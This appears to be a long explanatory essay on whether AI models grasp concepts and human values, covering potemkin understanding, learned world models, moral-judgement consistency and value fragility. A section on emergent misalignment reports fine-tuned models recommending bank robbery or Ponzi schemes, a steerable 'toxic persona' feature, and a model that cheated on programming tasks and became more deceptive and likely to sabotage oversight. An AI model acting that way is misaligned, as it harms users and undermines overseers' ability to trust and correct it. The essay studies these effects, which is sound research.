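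Staying close to the training data works well for portraits, because people want faces that look like faces, photographs supply millions of examples, and a modest search is enough to find a good one. It becomes a limit when the goal is something that the training data hardly contain. Erdil argued, for example, that systems that imitate people's actions would never come up with a plan that no person would have thought of. The defender of diffusion planners replied that a system can gradually learn to do new things by retraining on its own output. But retraining also moves the reference point that the system stays close to. Ten rounds of choosing the best of 150 outputs and retraining on the winners could multiply an outcome's probability by up to $150^{10}$, or about $6 \times 10^{21}$, a bound that hardly restricts the search.

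A commenter who sided with Soares proposed an experiment to separate the classifier's contribution from the diffusion model's. Researchers would train a diffusion model on every kind of image except those containing faces, then use a classifier to guide it towards faces. The commenter predicted that good faces would be very difficult or impossible to get this way, and that the results would look nightmarish. An adversarially trained classifier would give the best chance of producing good faces. If ordinary faces appeared, the classifier must have supplied much of what makes a face, since the diffusion model would never have seen one.

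## Do text generators grasp concepts or only reproduce how they are talked about?

Language models can define almost any concept, but people can easily mistake a good definition for understanding, just as they can a good portrait. With text, though, a tester can also ask the model to use the concept it has just defined and check whether the two answers are consistent.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

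In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. It correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. They also asked it to fill in the last word of the third line in a four-line ABAB poem. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o chose "soft", which sounds more like "frost" and "lost". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

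Mancoridis and colleagues call such failures potemkins, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. They argue that exams can test people's understanding of a concept with only a few of the countless possible questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, each with its own pattern of mistakes. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the error.

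They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that assigns 1 to valid uses and 0 to invalid ones. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of questions for which

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*.$$

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly has the concept. This inference can fail for a language model if the model can interpret the concept in ways no person would.

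For example, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways to sort 20 poems into haikus and other poems. If people only use the correct sorting and three wrong ones, three questions are enough to tell whether someone uses the correct one, because each question can rule out one mistake. A model that might use any of the million sortings has to be tested on all 20 poems. Like Yudkowsky's counting argument, this shows that a model could pass an exam without having the concept, but not that any model does.

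Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined these concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to use the concepts by classifying examples, generating new ones under extra constraints (such as including the word "gravity"), and editing examples so that they did or did not fit the concept.

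The table shows how often each model failed after giving a correct definition. The paper doubles the classification error rate so that guessing scores 1, but the table gives the undoubled rate. The last column comes from a separate check, in which each model wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept and later had to say which were which.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing | Contradicts itself |
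|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |

The consistency check separates two explanations for the failures. A model with a wrong but stable idea of a concept would agree with its own examples, while a model with conflicting ideas would often reject them. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts are incoherent. This conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contradicted themselves in almost a third of cases, compared with the half expected from guessing. It fits DeepSeek-R1 less well, since that model almost always agreed with itself but still failed many of the tasks.

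In another automated test, the models answered questions from a standard benchmark, wrote and answered related questions, and then graded their own answers, including versions with a deliberate error. On average, about 31 per cent of the grades were wrong. In one example, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked that answer as incorrect.

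Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because either the answer or the grade must be wrong. But a model can make an error without misunderstanding the concept, just as a student who understands averages can still add a column of numbers incorrectly.

### What the failure rates measure

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students can also memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding much. If so, a correct definition doesn't prove understanding in people either. The post also objects that nobody gave the same tasks to people, and that doubling the error rates makes them look worse. It wrongly halves the rates for generating and editing, which the paper hadn't doubled. Even with these lower figures, the critic accepts the results as some evidence that language models generalise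 badly, and doubts that people would fail as often.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the complaint about definitions. They simulated a stricter exam that also required up to four correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. The average score rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications. But ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. If all the questions were equally hard, these scores would mean about 85 and 91 per cent accuracy per question.

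Some of the tasks also test more than the concept. For a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which players choose their moves at random with fixed probabilities, a model had to invent a game whose equilibrium had specified probabilities. Someone who can define the concept might still get the algebra wrong. One of the constraints for symmetric games is impossible to meet if read literally. It allows no number to appear twice in the two players' payoffs, but every number in a symmetric game must appear at least twice, because the players' payoffs swap when their moves do. These difficulties can't fully explain the failures, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed only 22 per cent of the game theory generation tasks while Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all of them.

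The correct answers are less certain for psychological biases than for game theory, where they follow from the numbers. Three psychologists judged whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the majority view counted as correct. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from the majority view 41 per cent of the time, but were wrong for only 9 per cent of the game theory examples.

Test conditions also affect how well a model appears to grasp a concept. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies a distinction from linguistics between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, its expression on a particular occasion. A model may have an ability despite failing a test of it, as with the image model that seldom drew women in hats when asked, and one success isn't enough to show that the ability is there. Comparisons with people can also be unfair if the people receive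 instructions and practice but the models don't.

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't describe current systems. *KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models in Korean on sets of questions that require the same knowledge but make it progressively harder to apply. On the matched sets, no model did better at the hardest level than at the middle one. For three Korean models, misapplied knowledge accounted for 37.3 per cent of errors at the easiest level and 76.9 per cent at the hardest. When the researchers supplied the necessary knowledge, accuracy at the hardest level was still only 62.7 to 94.3 per cent. The gap between knowing and applying therefore remains, but people find application harder too, so the pattern alone isn't evidence that models misunderstand in an inhuman way.

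### Writing better than they judge

People can usually judge work that they couldn't produce, like the child who can't draw a face but would notice a missing nose. West, Lu and colleagues argued in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) that generative models can often produce work that they can't judge well. They compared models with people at producing good answers, choosing the best of several answers, and answering questions about their own output. The models often matched or beat people at producing answers but did worse on the other two tasks, which tested understanding.

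This was a reasonable worry about the text models of 2023. The comparison for images was weaker because one program drew the pictures and another answered questions about them, so a gap between their abilities doesn't show that either one fails to understand its own output.

Mancoridis and colleagues ran a similar test, a consistency check, on later models and found a much smaller gap in those trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself on only 1.5 per cent of its examples. However, when it graded its own answers to related questions, it was wrong about 33 per cent of the time, slightly more often than average. The LessWrong critic noticed this mismatch but had no explanation. It may arise because a model can choose easy examples when it writes its own, while the grading test contains subtle errors that it must find.

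### A board inside a model of Othello

A model's mistakes in ordinary language can't show what it has learned in the cases it gets right. *Against LLM Reductionism* argues that calling language models "just" pattern matchers wrongly implies that they only memorise, when there is evidence that they can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world. To test this, researchers train models on sequences that follow a known rule and compare what the models have learned with that rule.

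In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model learned to propose legal moves almost every time, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of its training data.

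They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. Small neural networks could do this accurately, but linear probes did badly, which raised the suspicion that the neural network probes were working out the board themselves. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that linear probes work well if they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. A disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to that player and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't combine the two, as with the direction of the light and the direction the sitter faces. The model had a simple representation of the board, but the earlier researchers had used the wrong labels for their probes.

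The strongest part of the experiment is the intervention, in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the activations until the probes' output showed a different colour for one disc, then let the model continue. If a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order, Black can play in the empty square because this traps the white disc. Changing the white disc to black makes the move illegal unless it traps discs along another line. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. Memorised games can't explain the predictions for these impossible boards, because the training data contained no such positions.

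This shows that the model tracked the board and used it to choose moves, but not that it had a single rule for flipping discs. The 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reported that many of the model's neurons respond to narrow local patterns of moves and discs. A large enough collection of rules based on such patterns can produce the right board in nearly every game. Such a collection resembles the fractured organisation that Kumar and colleagues found in the network that draws a skull.

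### Good directions from an impossible map

Checking only whether a model's next move is legal can make the model look better than it is. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns that hold six discs each. A program could list all seven columns as legal every turn without keeping track of any discs, and it would always be right for the first six moves and seldom wrong for some time afterwards.

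Vafa, who co-wrote the potemkin paper, developed a stricter test with Chen and others in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained language models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, each with a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The models nearly always suggested turns that existed and usually found a valid route.

The stricter test compares different histories. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, every continuation open to one is open to the other, so a model that tracks location should allow both the same continuations. If the taxis are at different corners, some continuation will usually be possible for only one, and the model should allow it only for that taxi. The test follows from a theorem about automata, which are machines with a fixed set of states, that two histories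 lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations.

The models trained on efficient routes often failed these tests. They might treat two taxis at the same corner differently because the taxis had arrived by different routes, or miss differences between corners that showed up only several turns later. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from a model's directions, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over one another.

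Even a low error rate can make such a map look terrible. If a model gets one turn in a thousand wrong, 10,000 journeys of 40 turns will produce 400 errors, each of which might add a street that doesn't exist. To allow for this, the researchers drew another map from correct directions with random mistakes added. It looked much more like Manhattan, so the number of errors alone couldn't explain the strange streets on the model's map.

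The faults had practical consequences. When the researchers forced occasional detours, the models trained on efficient routes often failed to recover. Even if the chance of a detour is only 1 per cent at each turn, about a third of 40-turn journeys will include at least one. A driver with a correct map can plan a new route after a detour, but a model that relies on the usual continuation of a familiar route may not be able to.

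Models trained on random wanderings through the city handled detours much better than those trained on efficient routes. Similarly, an Othello model trained on random legal games did much better on these tests than one trained on championship games. Expert games and efficient routes leave out most of the positions a player or driver could be in, so a model can predict them well without learning what happens elsewhere. The failures are therefore partly due to the training data and don't show that language models can't learn a coherent map. Portraits taken from the front similarly leave out most of the angles that would expose a bad model of a head.

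### Predicting planets without Newton's law

A model may also predict well because the task never requires the law behind the data. Take a planet that moves around its star in a circle at a steady speed. If $p_t$ is its position at step $t$, measured from the star, and it turns by an angle $\omega$ at each step, then

$$p_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\,p_t - p_{t-1}.$$

A program can work out $\cos(\omega)$ from three earlier positions and then predict the orbit forever. The formula contains no mass or force, and it would work just as well if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. The law can be detected only by comparing orbits of different sizes. Under Newton's law, a planet four times as far from the same star takes eight times as long to orbit it. A program that measures each planet's speed from its opening positions doesn't need this relationship.

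Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated solar systems in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a model to predict the next positions of planets, which it did well. Then they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. If the model had represented orbits through Newton's law, a little extra training should have led it to that law. Instead, the formulas looked nothing like Newton's and changed depending on which solar systems were used. The researchers think the model had learned separate shortcuts that worked for predicting positions but didn't carry over to predicting forces.

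That reading is plausible, but the test looks specifically for Newton's law. Kepler described planetary orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them with a force. A model that had learned Kepler's laws would understand a good deal about orbits and might still have no variable for force. Fine-tuning shows what a model learns easily from a few new examples, so failure is good evidence that the model doesn't organise its predictions around Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it has learned nothing general about orbits.

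### Proofs of new problems

The best evidence that language models do more than reproduce how people talk comes from mathematics. In July 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the competition's graders. The problems were new, and each required a written proof. Text that only sounds like a proof will almost certainly contain an invalid step, which experienced graders are good at finding.

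Results are harder to interpret when a system combines a language model with an outside checker. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous general method. Language models proposed changes to programs, and the system used automatic tests to select the changes that worked. The method was new, so the models could not have copied it from their training data. But the system could succeed even if most proposals were bad, so its success doesn't show that the language models could tell good proposals from bad ones.

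These achievements don't contradict the potemkin results. A person who could write an olympiad proof would hardly ever fail to complete a rhyme they had just explained, but a model may have one ability without the other. A good proof shows that the model can use the concepts in it, at least on that occasion, but is little evidence of how it handles rhyme. Developers have also trained recent models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, which goes beyond imitating text and penalises convincing nonsense. This works best where a program can check the answer. There is no such check for whether someone's Reddit post shows naive cynicism, so developers have to rely on people's judgement or on a reward model.

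## Do models apply moral concepts consistently in unfamiliar cases?

Unlike proofs and board games, moral concepts such as kindness don't come with right answers that are independent of opinion, so developers have to start from people's judgements. An experiment with generated faces shows that a model can learn to predict these judgements without learning what they are about.

### Looking trustworthy

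In *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (2022), Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues used StyleGAN2 to make about 1,000 portraits without obvious flaws. At least 30 online participants rated each face for each of 34 attributes, including age, happiness and trustworthiness, which gave 1,020,000 judgements.

The researchers then predicted the average rating $y$ from the 512 numbers that StyleGAN2 uses internally to describe a face,

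$$y = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_{512} z_{512}.$$

For most attributes, this weighted sum explained between half and four fifths of the variation in ratings of faces it had not been fitted to. That is close to the best possible result, since raters partly disagree with one another. Adding a multiple of the weights to a face's numbers also changes the impression the face makes. A face adjusted to look more trustworthy may smile more, and one adjusted to look smarter may gain glasses. In 20 further experiments with about 1,000 participants, ratings rose with the adjustment in every case but one.

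The model is accurate, and an intervention confirms it, but it captures only impressions. Peterson and colleagues stress that such impressions have "no necessary correspondence" to people's real attitudes or abilities. The faces in the main experiment didn't belong to real people, so the raters' judgments of trustworthiness couldn't be right or wrong.

Collecting more ratings wouldn't solve this. Suppose that each rating of a real person is the person's true trustworthiness, plus an error $b$ that all raters share, plus an individual error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $n$ ratings then has an expected squared error of

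$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If the shared error is 20 points on a 100-point scale and $\sigma$ is 30, increasing the number of raters from 30 to a million reduces the typical error only from 20.7 points to 20.0. Testing the model on new faces won't reveal the shared error, because the new ratings contain it too.

As with faces, we can ask whether a model that learns a value-laden concept from human judgements has learned the concept or only what appears to fit it. A model trained on ratings of kindness may learn only what seems kind at a glance, and a system tuned to maximise those ratings would then favour acts that seem kind, whether or not they are. Most people think they can be wrong about whether an act was kind, for instance because they didn't know why someone did it. Some concepts, such as whether a face looks familiar to you, depend only on the impression.

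### A model trained on moral verdicts

*Delphi* was an early attempt to train a language model directly on moral judgements. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), its training data contained 1.7 million examples of judgements about everyday situations, combined from several existing datasets. Crowdworkers had made the judgements, and Delphi's developers adopted them unchanged. The developers called them descriptive, meaning that the judgements record what people think.

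*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, describes the system as a model of $p(j \mid s)$, the probability of a judgement $j$ given a situation $s$. The paper points out that many of Delphi's judgements aren't moral ones. One was that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is medical advice. Another was that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee, which presumably reflects a religious rule.

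The reason behind a verdict matters in unfamiliar cases because different reasons apply to different situations. If soy milk is bad only for the drinker's health, there is nothing wrong with serving it to a guest who isn't allergic. But secretly serving it to an allergic guest would be morally wrong. A single verdict of "bad" doesn't show which reason, if any, the model is relying on.

The critique also argues that estimating $p(j \mid s)$ requires a representative sample of situations that call for moral judgement, and that it is unclear how to tell whether a sample is representative. Researchers studying faces can define a population and photograph people from it at random, but nobody has a comparable list of moral situations. People may also most want advice about situations that seldom occur.

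### Verdicts that change with the wording

The simplest test of consistency is to ask the same question in different words. In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) first gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set the best overall outcome against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, meaning they were more inclined to endorse doing nothing.

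An omission bias isn't necessarily inconsistent, since many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it. In the second experiment, which included 490 people, all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when the researchers rephrased the question so that "no" meant the opposite course of action. This bias is harder to defend, and people did not show it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in the models when the dilemmas were more realistic.

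Asking each question both ways separates the two biases. Let $a$ be how often a model endorses acting when "yes" means acting, and $a'$ how often it does so when "no" means acting. Its willingness to act, regardless of wording, is about $(a + a')/2$, and its bias towards "no" is $(a' - a)/2$. If $a$ is 20 per cent and $a'$ is 60 per cent, the willingness is 40 per cent and the bias 20 points. A researcher who used only the first wording would underestimate the model's willingness to act by half.

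Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral preferences, which had not allowed for such effects, cannot be upheld. This applies whether the findings were that models agree with people or that they don't.

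Language models generate their answers partly at random, so their verdicts can vary even when the wording of a question doesn't. If a model outputs "wrong" 80 per cent of the time, its answers to the same question will differ in $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32$ per cent of pairs. To test whether rewording a question has an effect, a researcher therefore has to ask each version many times and compare how often the model outputs "wrong".

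More recent tests go beyond rewording. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues wrote new scenarios that mix irrelevant details with morally important ones, and several models were worse than people at picking out what mattered. RIET Lab tested whether twelve frontier models could apply a moral principle to a situation and set out the steps to a verdict. The scores were low, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of the shortfall came from the required output format and how the task was framed. The models may be better at moral reasoning than such scores imply, but an ability that depends on the format is still a problem for someone who relies on a model's advice.

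### Telling moral competence from a facsimile

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and their co-authors use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding it. One co-author, the philosopher Joshua May, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate, in an article by his university's news service (UAB Reporter, 2026).

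Most existing tests measure performance. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar say in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations focus primarily on whether models match human judgements. Such evaluations have the same weakness as testing a face model on more ratings from the same raters. The models' training data also includes the standard dilemmas and much of what philosophers have written about them.

Haas and colleagues therefore recommend tests that a model is unlikely to pass by imitation:

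- *New dilemmas*, written so that the familiar or expected answer is wrong. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a very unusual family relationship.
- *New wording and formats* for the same dilemma. They cite research in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open response.
- *Changed details*, some morally relevant and some not. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, whereas it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday.

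The third test needs both relevant and irrelevant details. If a model condemns every lie, its verdict won't change with the day of the week, which is correct, but it won't change with the party either. If a model answers at random, its verdicts will change as often with the day as with the party. A simple score is the share of verdicts that change when a relevant detail changes, minus the share that change when an irrelevant one does. Both of these models score zero. A competent judge would score close to 100 per cent, provided that each relevant change calls for a different verdict.

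Someone has to decide which changes to a case are morally relevant, and people in different cultures may disagree. Haas and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that clever question design can't solve, and suggest an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. Some norms vary less than others, so a tester could begin with details that almost everyone considers irrelevant.

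May doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. The paper's argument by itself supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody has shown that current systems are competent. If existing tests can't establish competence, poor results on them don't rule it out, especially when answer formats affect the scores so much.

### From insecure code to general malice

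In 2025, Betley and colleagues found an effect called emergent misalignment, which suggests that language models link very different kinds of bad conduct internally. They fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The models then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they did so in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to a broader set of 48.

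*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the request presented it as educational. Insecure code alone therefore can't explain the change.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended these results in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its answers included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect, even though a reward is only a number and contains no examples of malice.

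To find out what had changed inside the models, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction $v$ in the activations. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning, and intervened on each by changing the activations $h$ at one layer,

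$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. With a positive $\alpha$, they made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and with a negative $\alpha$, they suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The strongest was usually active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several others related to sarcasm.

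Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. Suppose a malicious character writes insecure code half the time and a helpful assistant one time in twenty. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by ten, so three examples turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into even odds. If a user has asked for flawed code to use in a security course, a helpful assistant would be as likely as a malicious character to write it, so the example would leave the odds unchanged. Making a malicious character more likely is one way for fine-tuning to reduce the model's error on the training examples, though fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly.

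A character who writes insecure code but is otherwise decent would fit the training examples as well as one who is bad in general. As in Yudkowsky's counting argument, the data don't determine which one the model learns, so the result depends on the model's inductive bias. In these experiments, that bias favoured the generally bad character.

This result is encouraging in that it suggests models learn a general notion of good and bad conduct. If they had learned only separate lists of forbidden acts, training on code should not have affected their advice about money. The result is also worrying, because a few thousand narrow examples were enough to switch the model from good conduct to bad. The effect also works in the other direction. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned model on little more than a hundred examples of secure code, after which only 0.1 per cent of its answers were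 misaligned. With correct health advice instead, the figure was 0.5 per cent.

### How general is the notion?

The effect is well established for models trained on bad advice, but researchers disagree about its cause. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent for models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, measured on 168 prompts outside their training topics.

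*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to narrow fine-tuning eroding the model's safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got the same effect with a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. That version began with a misalignment score of 7 per cent, from a few narrow areas, and became about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version after fine-tuning on bad advice.

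Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that a general notion is involved. They measured how far the original model's activations for each of 822 prompts were from the average activations for the fine-tuning data. The further away a prompt was, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation averaged $-0.73$ over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This makes emergent misalignment look like ordinary generalisation, which weakens as cases become less familiar. However, they calculated the correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes the relationship look tighter than it would be for single answers.

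The format of the training examples also affected misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent, though the content stayed the same. They also looked for a single direction in the activations that represents misalignment. In one model, the directions for bad medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77 where 1 means identical, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated ($-0.04$). Removing the medical direction from the medically trained model reduced its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction increased it to 15.3 per cent.

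Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that were instructed to act evil. On average, the instructed models' maliciousness didn't depend on a prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data. The researchers take this as evidence that fine-tuning doesn't create a general evil persona. But results varied widely among the four models tested. In one, the correlation between distance and maliciousness was as strong under the evil instruction as after fine-tuning, and in another it was strongly positive.

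Nadaf's experiments are evidence for a shared notion that exists before fine-tuning. He had a 14-billion-parameter model process the same responses twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the responses were identical, differences in the activations reflected how the speaker had been described. The main directions of difference overlapped across four subjects, including code, far more than chance would predict. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the misalignment rate was zero instead of 27.7 per cent, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

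This is strong evidence that the directions can control behaviour. The prevention result is weaker than it sounds, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, leaving little to generalise. The experiments used only one model. In its free-form answers, insecure code didn't cause more misalignment than educational code, so the result of Betley and colleagues' most informative control did not replicate at this scale.

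These results make a single internal switch for "bad" unlikely, as do Wang and colleagues' data, in which different training sets activated different combinations of features and led to different kinds of misconduct. The toxic persona made a model recommend more crimes but didn't make it less accurate about facts. The features also seem to describe characters more than acts. When the researchers strengthened the toxic persona, the model answered like a comically evil villain. A model could represent how villains talk in detail and still fail to identify a subtle wrong committed by a polite person, much as Peterson and colleagues' model captures who looks trustworthy rather than who is.

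### Representing, stating and acting

Zhu and Lazar (2026) say in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that capable AI systems need to identify, understand and respond to moral reasons, and constrain their behaviour accordingly. A model can do some of this without the rest. It may represent a value (its activations distinguish good conduct from bad), state the value when asked, or act on it when nobody has mentioned it.

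Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the answers of fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, and checked a sample of the worst answers by hand. The original model could therefore recognise the misconduct that its copies produced, which illustrates the difference between representing a moral concept and acting on it. The experiment doesn't show whether the copies could still recognise the misconduct, but a little good data quickly reversed the change in their behaviour, which suggests that they retained most of what they had learned before fine-tuning.

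A model's stated values also may not match its judgements of particular cases, just as a model that defines a concept correctly may be unable to use it. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues in which the values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 professed barely predicted their judgements of concrete cases. Both models are now old, and people are often inconsistent in the same way.

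Most of the evidence on emergent misalignment concerns what models say, for example when asked what they would do as ruler of the world. Recommending a bank robbery is harmful in itself, but it doesn't show what the model would do with access to a bank's computers. Harmless answers can also be misleading. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions, but in other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Its toxic persona feature was also more active than before, so its activations indicated a problem that its answers to the standard questions did not.

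## Does success with faces show that an AI could learn human values?

Grace's analogy is that trained models seldom leave anything essential out of faces, so perhaps they wouldn't leave anything essential out of human values either. For this to show that an advanced AI would act well, four premises have to hold:

1. Trained generators leave nothing important out of faces.
2. A system can learn values in the same way as faces.
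3. What the system learns is what guides its actions.
4. Any remaining error is small in the sense that matters.

The evidence on faces supports the first premise if "important" features are basic ones, such as having a nose. It supports the premise less well if they also include details such as round pupils or matching reflections in the eyes. The other premises are about more than faces.

Grace describes the remaining error as a distance, $d$, between the values that developers train for and the values that the AI ends up with. She argues that $d$ doesn't have to be zero, because people's values differ too, and even one person might end up with different values depending on how they reflected on them. She expects $d$ to be small because it shrinks with more data, and because AI already comes close to the real thing in what it has learned so far. She makes an exception for a system that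 understands its situation and only pretends to have the desired values, since its real values could be almost anything. Still, in a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she recalled estimating a 19 per cent chance that AI would destroy the world, and said she might now go higher.

### Leaving something out

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives three examples of a mind with almost all human values. The first lacks boredom and replays one perfect experience forever. The second wants the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it has done either. The third makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He doesn't claim that every omission would be this harmful. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities,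 and suggests that people might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just these few.

Grace's answer, that trained models make small errors instead of dropping whole components, can be right even if Yudkowsky is right about omissions. Suppose that the value of a future depends on ten goods, and that $x_1, \dots, x_{10}$ are the shares of resources that go to each:

$$V = (x_1 x_2 \cdots x_{10})^{1/10}.$$

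The best plan gives each good a tenth. If a system gives five of them 11 per cent and the other five 9 per cent, the future is only 0.5 per cent less valuable, but if it leaves one out, the value is zero.

Yudkowsky and Soares have since conceded part of this. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says they don't consider the future without novelty plausible. Their reason is that engineers who could give a superintelligence every good value except novelty could almost certainly also stop it from acting before they had finished. They keep the example to show that a mind can share most human desires and still produce a terrible future.

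However, a missing nose is unusually easy to correct in training. Nearly every portrait shows a nose, so a generator that left it out would be wrong nearly every time. Two of Yudkowsky's omissions might hardly ever cause an error in training, because people who feel that they have helped a friend usually have, and the happy people in the examples are all conscious. A system that valued only the feeling, or only the outward signs of happiness, would fit almost all of these examples. Similarly, Okawa and colleagues' model learned to draw triangles when the only small shapes it had seen were triangles. Text helps more than pictures of smiling people would, because people write about delusions, dreams and false friends, where what someone feels doesn't match the facts.

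### How small is a small error?

Yudkowsky also claimed that subtler errors would do serious damage. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if you had an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting future would fall off rapidly. Whether that is true depends on how you measure the size of an error.

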